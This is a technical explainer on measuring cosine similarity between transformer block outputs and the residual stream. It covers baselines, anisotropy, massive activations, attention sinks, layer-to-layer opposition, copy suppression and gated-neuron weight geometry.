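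"Refining" can also cover quite large changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. In the family stories, the last few layers of almost all the models moved probability away from the family words and made the prediction less certain. In the most striking case, Phi-4-Reasoning on ten-hop stories, the logit lens gave the right answer up to half the time at intermediate layers but only a tenth of the time at the last layer. Part of that loss may come from the prompt, which lacked the chat format used in the model's later training.

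## Baselines, shared directions and very large activations

A mean cosine of −0.1 may show that a block responds to what is in the stream, but the block's writes may also have that same mean cosine with any token's stream. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what the cosine would be if each write were unrelated to its own incoming state.

### The chance level for random directions

Suppose the write $u$ is fixed and the incoming state $h$ is equally likely to point in any direction of a $d$-dimensional space. Turn the axes so that the first one lies along $u$. The cosine $c$ is then just the first coordinate of $h/|h|$. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so each averages $1/d$. Therefore

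$$\mathbb{E}[c] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{SD}(c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

The standard deviation is about 0.016 at $d = 4096$, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.011 at $d = 8192$, the width of the 70B model.

By this standard, even small cosines are significant. Deleting one of 400 equally strong features gives a cosine of −0.05, which is more than three standard deviations from zero at $d = 4096$. The mean of 1,000 independent cosines would have a standard deviation of only 0.0005, so an even smaller average would be significant. Nearly every block in a trained model would pass this test, so we learn little when one does. Tokens in the same prompt aren't independent, and real writes and states don't spread evenly over all the dimensions.

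### Few dimensions and a shared direction

In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that 500 to 800 principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) account for 80 percent of the variance in a layer's writes, in the layers they focused on. If writes and states both spread evenly over the same 600 dimensions, the chance standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{600}$, or 0.041. For vectors that average to zero but vary more in some directions than in others, it is roughly

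$$\text{SD}(c) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_u \Sigma_h)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_u)\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)}},$$

where $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_h$ are the covariance matrices of the writes and the states, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The chance level goes up when writes and states vary most in the same directions. When they vary in different directions, it can even fall below $1/\sqrt d$.

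Patrawala and colleagues measured a chance level of this kind for the cosine between the writes of neighbouring layers. They took the two writes from different tokens and got a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the standard deviation for random directions. A cosine of −0.1 is six standard deviations from zero using the random-direction figure and three using theirs. A cosine of −0.05 is only 1.4 standard deviations from their mean. The chance level for the cosine between a write and its incoming state has to be measured separately.

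The states of different tokens also tend to point the same way, which is the anisotropy mentioned earlier. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models a state as a direction shared by the whole layer plus noise. If the noise is $\rho$ times as long as the shared part and unrelated from token to token, two states have a cosine of about $1/(1+\rho^2)$. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures $\rho$ using one average state for each type of token. It was around 0.8 in GPT-2's early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer, and settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma 2. This formula gives cosines of about 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 for those values, but individual states vary more than the averages, so their cosines would be lower. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability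 Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports mean cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random states at the layers examined in 21 models.

A shared direction among the states doesn't bias $c$ unless the writes have a shared direction too. Split each into its average over tokens and a remainder, $h = \mu + x$ and $u = \nu + y$. Then

$$u \cdot h = \nu\cdot\mu + \nu\cdot x + y\cdot\mu + y\cdot x.$$

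The two middle terms average to zero over tokens. The term $\nu\cdot\mu$ is the same at every token, so only $y \cdot x$ reflects how the block treats one token's state differently from another's.

Suppose $\mu$ has length 8 and $x$ adds a component of length 6 at right angles to it, so that every state has length 10. Let each write have length 5, and let their average $\nu$ have length 3 and a cosine of −0.5 with $\mu$. Then $\nu\cdot\mu = -12$, and the mean cosine is $-12/50 = -0.24$ even if $y$ is unrelated to $x$. A consistently negative sign was the best argument for reading negative cosines as erasure, but a block can produce one by adding nearly the same vector to every state. Although such a block does shorten the stream's shared component, what it removes doesn't depend on the individual state.

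### Pairing a write with another token's state

The most useful baseline pairs tokens at random and computes the cosine between a block's write at one token and the same block's incoming state at the other. Over many pairs, this amounts to drawing writes and states independently from their measured distributions. It keeps the shared directions, the uneven spread and the variation in length, and removes only the link between a write and its own incoming state. If the ordinary mean is −0.30 and the mismatched mean is −0.24, the link accounts for −0.06. This baseline uses the saved vectors, so it needs no further runs of the model.

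The baseline depends on which other token supplies the state. A token from the same prompt shares the topic, and a token at the same position in another prompt shares the position. Suppose a block writes the negative of the current token's embedding. If the state comes from a random token, the cosine mostly disappears, and the effect looks specific to the current token. If the state comes from the same word in another text, most of the cosine remains, which shows that the block responds to the word and hardly at all to its context.

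One can also compute the cosine for artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the measured means and covariances. If real mismatched pairs give clearly different cosines, something beyond these statistics affects the result, such as a few very large states.

A difference from a mismatched baseline is unsurprising. Patrawala and colleagues point out that neighbouring layers could not realistically be independent, because the later layer reads a stream that includes the earlier layer's write. Independence is also unrealistic between a block and its incoming state. The size and sign of the difference are therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

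An untrained model of the same architecture is another baseline. Its random output weights have no systematic relation to the stream, so $c$ should stay close to zero at every block. A pattern of signs that appears only after training is therefore learned, but training can produce either a shared direction or a response to particular tokens, and this baseline doesn't distinguish them.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, used untrained models and shuffled layer order as controls for the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' states. The shuffling control is weak evidence because each state contains the one before it, so shuffling would lower the similarity between neighbours even in an untrained network.

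### Subtracting the means

Instead of estimating the effect of shared directions, one can remove them first and compute

$$\cos(u - \nu,\; h - \mu).$$

Mean-centering subtracts the average vector over tokens, whereas LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a single vector's coordinates. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the practice to 2018 work on word embeddings by Mu and Viswanath, who found that the mean and a few other dominant directions mostly encoded word frequency. Removing them improved results on other tasks.

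Subtracting the averages can change the cosine substantially. In the earlier two-token example, the states were (3, 4) and (3, −4), the writes were (1, −2) and (1, 2), and the cosine was −0.45 at both tokens. The average state is (3, 0) and the average write is (1, 0). After subtraction, the states are (0, 4) and (0, −4), the writes are (0, −2) and (0, 2), and both cosines are −1. The block therefore reinforces the part of the state that the tokens share while directly opposing the part that differs between them.

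Neither the raw cosine nor the centred cosine can replace the other. The formulas for length and turning angle need the raw cosine, because the model adds the whole write to the whole stream. The centred cosine describes only how the block acts on differences between tokens, and it depends on the sample. If the sample contains only maths problems, whatever marks a text as mathematics is part of the average and gets subtracted, whereas in a mixed sample it would remain.

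Centring can also remove useful information. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), mean subtraction raised the correlation between survey data and the distances between a model's states for 169 demographic groups from 0.19 to 0.30. But the study relied on comparisons within a single type of group, and for these the correlation fell in all three types tested, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38. The study therefore kept the raw states.

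### When one coordinate decides the cosine

Some states have a more extreme problem, in which a few coordinates account for nearly all of the length. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a coordinate value that exceeds 100 in size and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in that state. In one state of Llama 2 7B, the two largest values were about 2,600 and 1,500 in size, and the median was 0.2. Those two coordinates give the state a length of about 3,000. If the other 4,094 all had the median size, their combined length would be about 13.

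A milder example shows what this does to the cosine. Let a state have one coordinate of 100, with the remaining coordinates forming a vector of length 10. A block writes a vector of length 5 that has −1 in the large coordinate and is otherwise at right angles to the state. Then

$$c = \frac{-1 \times 100}{5 \times \sqrt{100^2 + 10^2}} \approx -0.20.$$

The write reduces one coordinate by 1 percent and leaves the strength of everything else in the state unchanged, yet the cosine is the same as for completely deleting one of 25 equal features. Without the large coordinate, the cosine would be zero. Raising the coordinate from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the cosine, because it is already close to its limit of −1/5, which is the write's entry in that coordinate divided by the write's length. For a state with one massive activation, $c$ therefore measures little more than one coordinate of the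 write.

In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel described a related problem. A few "rogue" dimensions, often just one to three, dominated cosine similarities in models such as BERT and GPT-2, but they were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Timkey and van Schijndel suggested standardising each coordinate before comparing vectors. Massive activations, by contrast, occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked for coordinates that are fairly large at many tokens, and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations. Leaving out the few extreme tokens would therefore still leave some coordinates with an outsized influence on the cosine.

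Massive activations strongly affect a model's performance, even though they carry almost no information about the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero at one layer of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference, so they behave like constants stored in the residual stream.

### First tokens and attention sinks

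Most massive activations are at the first token of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put vocabulary items in the first position one at a time and found that over 98 percent developed massive activations in all seven models tested. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves the token's representation towards a direction that triggers a very large MLP write. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single coordinate of that MLP's input controls whether the massive activations appear.

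In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes the massive values, and the MLP in the 31st of the 32 layers writes their negatives. In the models studied, the blocks in between typically write amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those coordinates. At the first token, the early MLP therefore has a very large relative write size, the blocks in between have tiny ones, and the late MLP has a cosine near −1. The late MLP does erase the massive values, but they are the same in every text.

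How much massive activations affect an average cosine depends on how the average is computed. For example, a late MLP might cancel massive activations at the first token of a 100-token prompt, where the state and the write both have length 3,000 and the cosine is −1. At the other 99 tokens, the states might have length 10, the writes length 3, and the cosine might be 0.3. The mean cosine is then 0.287, so the first token has little effect on it. The pooled formula, which treats the whole table of tokens as one vector, gives −0.999.

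A single token can also distort the mean of the relative write size, because $r$ has no upper limit. At the block that creates the massive activations, the first token might have a state of length 10 and a write of length 3,000, so that $r = 300$. If $r$ is 0.3 at each of the other 99 tokens, the mean is 3.3, eleven times the value at those tokens, while the median is still 0.3.

The first position also adds little data. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later text can't change the states there. If a model starts every text with the same special token, the cosines at that position are therefore the same for every prompt, and ten prompts give only one measurement.

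Dropping the first token doesn't always solve the problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only there in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B they also occurred at the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". It is safer to look for affected tokens by the length of their states, for example by flagging any state more than ten times as long as the layer's median. (The cutoff is arbitrary, so it belongs in the write-up.)

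The affected tokens are usually attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes another class of sinks, found in some models, with different properties from the sink at the start of the text. But sinks don't always have massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model that normalises each block's output as well as its input, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of sinks barely changed.

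Sinks also affect what attention writes at ordinary tokens. A head that attends almost entirely to a sink writes nearly the same vector at every token, which may be one source of the shared direction $\nu$. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), that vector is often close to zero, so the head writes almost nothing. If most heads in a block do this at a token, the block's write there is tiny, but its cosine still has the same weight in the average as the cosine at any other token.

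A first token with a very long state vector can make the other tokens' states look more alike than they are. A common measure of anisotropy is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along their dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this share is at least the first token's share of the total squared length. If the first state has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 10, the measure is at least 0.99, even if the shorter states point in unrelated directions. In their experiments, which used GSM8K problems as most of the published cosine profiles do, the length of the first token's state jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers.

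Averaging the states of a whole prompt into one vector has a similar effect. In the same example, the first token contributes a vector of length 10 to the average and the other 99 tokens together contribute one of length about 1, so the averages of any two prompts have a cosine of about 0.99. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* shows that averaging inflates similarity even when the first token's state isn't unusually large, because it shrinks the noise but not the shared direction. In its model, if two single states have a cosine of 0.5, two averages over 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.99.

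Ordinary tokens may still fall into two groups after the first token is separated out. Patrawala and colleagues found two peaks in the cosines between neighbouring layers' writes, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with few values around −0.1. A mean over both groups could therefore be a value that few individual cosines are close to.

### Calibrating against residual accumulation

The effective-depth study by Gahtan and colleagues is a good example of how to calibrate a similarity score. Residual accumulation alone keeps their score below 2, even if every layer writes something completely new, so a low score doesn't show that depth is unused.

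Two calculations help explain why most models scored even lower than completely new writes would. The first used the measured sizes of the writes but assumed the writes were uncorrelated, and it predicted scores that were too high for all sixteen models. The second added the measured correlations between writes, and its predictions were too low for all sixteen. Correlated writes are therefore enough to explain the shortfall, and real states are somewhat more varied than those correlations imply.

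They also ran artificial data through the same calculation. States that were exactly orthogonal across 32 layers scored 0.996 of the maximum. Independent random states scored 0.258 of it, because with 10,000 samples and 1,024 dimensions, even unrelated data look slightly similar. Using the formula's maximum as the baseline for unrelated layers would therefore overstate that baseline by a factor of about four.

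The first token raised the score in some models and lowered it in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, its state was up to 310 times as long as those of other tokens, and using only the second token instead moved the score from 24 to 41 percent below the value for completely new writes. The same change moved Gemma 3 12B, the only model above that value, from 17 percent above it to well below it. In Qwen3.5 27B, the change raised the score from 31 to 16 percent below that value.

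They report that the score divided by the number of layers is nearly the same before and after training, differing by at most 0.018. But for Qwen3.5 2B, which has 24 layers, the ratio is 0.063 before training and 0.045 after, which corresponds to scores of about 1.5 and 1.1. Identical states would score 1, and completely new writes would score 1.92. The architecture explains why both ratios are low, but training clearly made this model's states more alike.

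Residual cosine similarity doesn't have the same built-in floor. If a write is unrelated to all earlier writes, its cosine with their sum is zero, however many there are. But a slight correlation between writes adds up. Suppose all writes have the same length and any two have a cosine of $\rho$. After $n$ writes, starting from an empty stream, the next one has

$$c = \frac{n\rho}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}.$$

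For $\rho = 0.05$, the cosine is 0.13 after 10 writes, 0.18 after 40 and 0.20 after 80, approaching $\sqrt\rho \approx 0.22$. A small component shared by all the writes could therefore make the cosine rise gradually with depth, even if later blocks behave no differently from earlier ones. Such a component could not produce the negative values in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B or the abrupt change of sign that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle.

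### The choice of coordinates

Cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives a general warning about this. In some linear models of the kind used for recommendations, one can stretch a coordinate of the item vectors and shrink the matching coordinate of the user vectors without changing any prediction. This changes the cosines between items, so they can't be a fact about what the model has learned.

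The warning applies less strongly to the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer. Stretching one coordinate changes the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, and adjusting the weights generally cannot undo that change for every input. Rotating the whole stream and the weights together preserves the predictions, but it also preserves every cosine. The stream's coordinates are therefore less arbitrary than those of a recommendation model.

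The cosine between a state and a write can be computed on the raw vectors or after scaling both by the learned factors $\gamma$ that a later block applies to its input. Each block has its own $\gamma$, so the scaled cosine depends on the block. For example, the state (3, 1) and the write (−1, 3) are at right angles, so their raw cosine is 0. Scaling by $\gamma = (2, 1)$ gives (6, 1) and (−2, 3), with a cosine of −0.41. Scaling by $\gamma = (1, 2)$ gives (3, 2) and (−1, 6), with a cosine of +0.41. The raw cosine correctly describes what happens to the stream's length, but the same write could oppose the stream after one block's scaling and reinforce it after another's.

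### What a careful report includes

A profile of mean cosines over depth is a reasonable start. To make it possible to interpret, a report should add:

- the exact pair of vectors for each block, how the prompts were weighted, and whether the hook saved the write itself or an earlier output;
- the relative write size next to each cosine, as a median, because a few tokens can dominate the mean;
- the spread of the cosines over tokens, at least as quartiles and preferably as a histogram for the blocks that the argument depends on;
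- separate results for the first token and for any other token with an unusually long state, along with the rule for identifying them;
- the cosine with mismatched states, ideally for both random partners and the same word in another context, and the cosine after mean subtraction;
- an error range from resampling whole prompts. If prompt averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, ten prompts leave a standard error of about 0.01, which is enough to move a zero crossing by several layers where the curve is flat.

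An MLP might have a median cosine of −0.12, with half of the tokens between −0.20 and −0.03, a median relative write size of 0.1, and a median cosine of −0.10 for mismatched tokens. Most of the negative cosine would then come from a direction that the tokens share, and "erases features" would be a poor description of the block, even though its average cosine is many times the chance level for random directions.

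## Comparing a write with single earlier writes, heads and neurons

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and every write so far, so the cosine of a new write with the stream is also a sum, with one term for each of those vectors. Call the embedding $w_0$ and the earlier writes $w_1, \dots, w_n$. Substituting $h = \sum_j w_j$ into the definition of $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{u \cdot h}{|u|\,|h|} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \frac{|w_j|}{|h|}\,\cos(u, w_j).$$

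Each earlier vector contributes its cosine with the new write, multiplied by its own length relative to the stream. (For an MLP, the earlier writes include the attention write from the same layer.)

If a block's write has a cosine of −0.2 with an earlier write that is one fifth as long as the stream, that pair adds only −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04 to $c$. Other terms can easily cancel it:

| Vector in the stream | Length relative to the stream | Cosine with the new write | Contribution to $c$ |
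|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| First write | 0.8 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| Second write | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Third write | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.04 |

*Contributions to the cosine of a new write, for a stream made up of four vectors at right angles to each other.*

The new write opposes two of the four vectors and reinforces the other two, but $c$ is 0. Detecting these effects requires comparing the write with each vector separately.

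### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala and colleagues compared the writes of whole layers. They computed the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers at each of about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged it over tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and the most strongly opposed pairs reached −0.4. The writes of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or somewhat aligned. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the reason may be dropout, which randomly sets parts of a block's output to zero during training, but they didn't test this.

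How much of the earlier write a cosine of −0.2 removes depends on the two lengths. The share of a vector $w$ that is present in another vector $u$ is

$$\frac{u \cdot w}{|w|^2} = \frac{|u|}{|w|}\cos(u, w),$$

which *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* calls the projection ratio. If both writes have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 gives a ratio of −0.2, so the later layer takes away a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. If the later write is twice as long, it takes away two fifths. A typical layer in these models therefore leaves most of its neighbour's write in place, unless its own write is much longer.

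Opposition between neighbouring layers can also explain only part of a strongly negative $c$, which a layer in the first half of a Llama model might have. If the previous layer's write is 0.3 times as long as the stream and has a cosine of −0.2 with the current layer's write, it contributes −0.06 to $c$. Layers further apart mostly had cosines of zero or above, so most of any remaining negative value would have to come from the embedding, which Patrawala and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

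Training produces the opposition. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5 percent of the way through pretraining. By 21 percent, after about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared between layers in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in the same way.

Most of the opposition comes from MLPs. An MLP's write tended to oppose both the previous MLP's write and the attention write just before it. Attention writes were positively aligned with attention writes in other layers and opposed only MLP writes from earlier layers. This fits the difference between attention and MLP cosines that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen3.

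Opposition varies by token. Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 essays, memos and similar texts, and counted how many of its 31 neighbouring pairs of layers had a cosine below −0.1 at each token. The count averaged 12.4 for line breaks and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". They suggest that tokens such as digits and punctuation get more correction because their meaning depends more on context. Some of their examples are weaker evidence than they appear. "Jul" and "Today" each occurred 100 times with the same count every time, but Llama's chat format opens every conversation with the same date line, so each token was in effect measured only once. In a separate check on long WikiText documents, the count rose by about one for every additional 1,000 tokens of context, which fits their suggestion better.

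### Whether the later layer responds to the earlier one

Two layers could write in opposite directions because both respond to something else. To test for a direct effect, Patrawala and colleagues replaced one layer's write $a$ with $(1+\alpha)\,a$ before the next layer read the stream. This removes the write at $\alpha = -1$ and doubles it at $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ rose, the cosine between $a$ and the next layer's write fell almost linearly. When $a$ was removed, the cosine became positive, most strongly in the early layers, so the next layer partly restored what was missing. The response began to level off once the earlier write was more than two or three times its normal size.

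This is good evidence of a direct effect, but normalisation makes it harder to interpret. An attention block reads only the direction of the stream, so doubling $a$ gives it the same input as halving everything else. The layer may be responding to the increase in $a$ or to the decrease in the rest. Scaling another part of the stream by the same length would be a useful control.

The researchers then looked at which parts of the earlier write the next layer removes. They used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix $J$ that approximates how the layer's write $b$ responds to a small change $\Delta$ in its input:

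$$b(\Delta) \approx b + J\Delta.$$

The approximation was off by about 5 percent for changes up to a tenth the size of the earlier write. They averaged $J$ with its transpose and computed the eigenvectors of the result. For an eigenvector $v$ of length 1, the eigenvalue is $\lambda = v \cdot Jv$, the part of the response along $v$.

They did this for 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other and 50 in which they didn't. In each case, they took the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to the earlier write. In the opposing cases, the eigenvalues formed the two clusters described earlier, at −1 (full reversal) and 0.5 (reinforcement). In the others, they clustered around 0. The correction is therefore selective, since a layer that simply scaled down its neighbour's write would give a single negative value. Such a mixture could still produce a mild overall effect. Suppose the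 layer fully reverses directions that hold 30 percent of the earlier write's squared length, reinforces directions that hold another 20 percent by half, and leaves the rest alone. The net response along the earlier write is then −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2.

However, the 50 directions account for only a little over 15 percent of the earlier write's squared length, so most of it could behave differently. Also, an eigenvalue of 0 means only that the layer's response to a direction is at right angles to it, not that there is no response.

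### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues hypothesize that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the ones that don't fit. They call this "propose and reject". At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would keep only the right one. This would explain why the correction is selective and why it increases with context. They did not test the hypothesis directly. A test would have to identify the features that the next layer removes and check whether they fit the context worse than the ones it keeps.

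They also considered whether normalisation causes the opposition, but results from Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 count against this. Normalising a block's input removes information about the stream's length, so the block might err towards writing too much, and the next layer would then correct the excess. Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output, which should make the stream's length easier to predict, yet its opposition is stronger than Gemma 1's. The opposition is also strong in OLMo 2, which normalises outputs instead of inputs.

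It is still unclear why a model would write something only to remove it one layer later. The information may be useful even if it lasts only one layer, because the next attention block can copy it to later positions before the MLP removes it from the original one. This would fit the larger role of MLPs in the correction, but it is also speculative.

### Heads that cancel earlier outputs

A layer's write combines the outputs of many heads and neurons, so one head can erase something without changing the layer's cosine much. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* described a clear case in 2023, in a small research model with four layers. Over 300 samples of training text, the paper used a projection ratio to track how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention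 block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote against the earlier head's output and together removed a median of 91 percent of it, or roughly 15 percent each.

The researchers tested whether the six heads were responding to the earlier head by subtracting its output from the input the six heads use to compute their values. The projection ratio after the block then stayed at 0.91, so nearly all of the erasure depended on the earlier head's output being in that input.

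The erased output seems to have depended little on the text. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom". When the researchers decoded the early head's output with the output layer, it appeared to favour "bottom" over "top", but it did so just as much when they gave the head unrelated text. Three other prompts gave the same result. At least part of what the later heads remove may therefore be nearly constant, like the shared directions that can make an average cosine negative. Removing it would still be erasure, but what is erased wouldn't depend on the context.

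*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what one attention head does in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already occurred. Head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero) attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head's weights suggest that it can do this for most words. For 85 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. When the researchers removed everything it does except this copy suppression, the head kept 77 percent of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

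This head lowers the logit of a word that several earlier blocks may have helped predict, so comparing its output with one earlier write at a time could miss what it does. The head would also hardly affect $c$, since lowering one word's logit changes only a small part of the stream.

GPT-2 is also one of the models in which neighbouring layers do not systematically oppose each other. In the four-layer model, the erasing heads are two layers above the head whose output they remove. So a model can erase information even if the cosines between neighbouring layers' writes aren't negative.

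### Opposition that is already there

Copy suppression helps explain self-repair, in which removing one component has less effect than expected because later components seem to compensate. If earlier components no longer predict "love", the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so its effect disappears too. In a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to this head and a similar one.

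Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way, with later units opposing an earlier one in every ordinary run. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two MLP neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to the values they have for a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other units in later layers contributed to the margin.

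Of 81 later units, 68 had contributions that changed reliably and almost linearly with the first neurons' signal. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted two steps in between fairly well. As the signal grew, the contributions of 52 units fell, counteracting it, while those of the other 16 reinforced it. The ratio of 52 to 16 isn't an estimate for whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for "true" and "false". In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same kind of relationship, and all seven counteracted the signal.

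These straight lines resemble the scaling results for neighbouring layers, but they measure a different kind of opposition. Two writes can cancel each other's effect on an answer even when they are almost at right angles, so a small cosine doesn't show that their effects are unrelated. Suppose the margin depends only on the first coordinate of the stream, and two blocks write (1, 3, 0) and (−1, 0, 3). Their effects on the margin cancel exactly, but the cosine between the writes is only −0.1.

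A later unit responded more strongly when its input weights were better aligned with the first neuron's output direction. The rank correlation between alignment and response strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

### The input and output weights of a neuron

We can also compare the input direction $w_{\text{in}}$ and output direction $w_{\text{out}}$ of a single neuron, which requires only the weights and no text. In a simple MLP, a neuron adds more of what activated it if the cosine between these directions is close to 1, and removes some of it if the cosine is close to −1.

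In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine between each neuron's input and output directions in two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Pythia model. The cosines mostly lay between −0.8 and 0.8. Almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had nearly opposite input and output directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. The paper lists this among the results that they don't fully understand. It does suggest that each of these neurons reduces the stream's component in one direction at nearly every token, because the activation function makes little difference to a neuron that is almost always on.

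A neuron whose input and output weights have a cosine of −0.8 can still write in a direction that has a positive dot product with the stream. Suppose $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{out}} = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and the stream is (3, 5). The neuron is active because the first coordinate is positive, and its output reduces that coordinate. But the dot product of its output direction with the stream is −2.4 + 3 = 0.6, so the neuron raises $c$.

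Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a second input direction, $w_{\text{gate}}$. For a normalised stream $x$, the neuron writes

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

(Gemma uses a similar function instead of Swish.) In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified the neurons of 12 gated models by the cosines between these three directions. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is above 0.5 and a depletion neuron if it is below −0.5. They avoid simpler words such as "increase" because the two directions are never quite the same. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin", which is related but new.

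In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote roughly along or against one of their two input directions, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half did. More than 80 percent of these were enrichment neurons whose gate direction was roughly at right angles to the output. Depletion neurons were comparatively rare and mostly in the last layers.

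### Why the neuron weights don't match the depth profile

This is nearly the reverse of the depth profile for MLP writes. Tan and colleagues found that MLPs in Qwen models wrote against the stream in the middle layers and along it in the upper layers. Both studies included Qwen2.5, so the mismatch isn't simply a difference between model families.

One likely reason is that a median over neurons counts each neuron once, while the MLP's write depends on how strongly each one is active. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, found a strong negative correlation in OLMo 7B between a neuron's input-output cosine and how often its gate is positive. Depletion neurons therefore tend to have positive gates more often than enrichment neurons, and could affect the write more than their number suggests.

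Negative gates may also matter. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so an enrichment neuron with a negative gate weakens the direction it would otherwise strengthen. Suppose $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ point in the same direction and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = 2$ at every token. The neuron writes $+1.46\,w_{\text{out}}$ when the gate value is 1 and $-0.54\,w_{\text{out}}$ when it is −1. If the gate value is −1 at 80 percent of tokens and 1 at the rest, the average write is $-0.14\,w_{\text{out}}$, which depletes the direction.

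Running the models on text is the only way to tell whether either effect is large enough to explain the mismatch. Apart from any constant term, the dot product of an MLP's write with the stream is a sum over neurons, where each neuron contributes its activation times $w_{\text{out}} \cdot h$. Computing these contributions would show which neurons make $c$ positive or negative at a given layer.

Context can reverse the effect expected from a neuron's weights. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B has an output direction that corresponds to the word "again". The cosine between its input and output directions is −0.85, so Gerstner and Schütze class it as a depletion neuron. But after "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the write and makes "again" more likely.

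In GPT-2, neurons with opposite input and output directions are mostly in the early layers, while in the newer gated models they are mostly in the late ones. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models work quite differently inside. The gate may be the cause, but GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its training data, normalisation and use of dropout.

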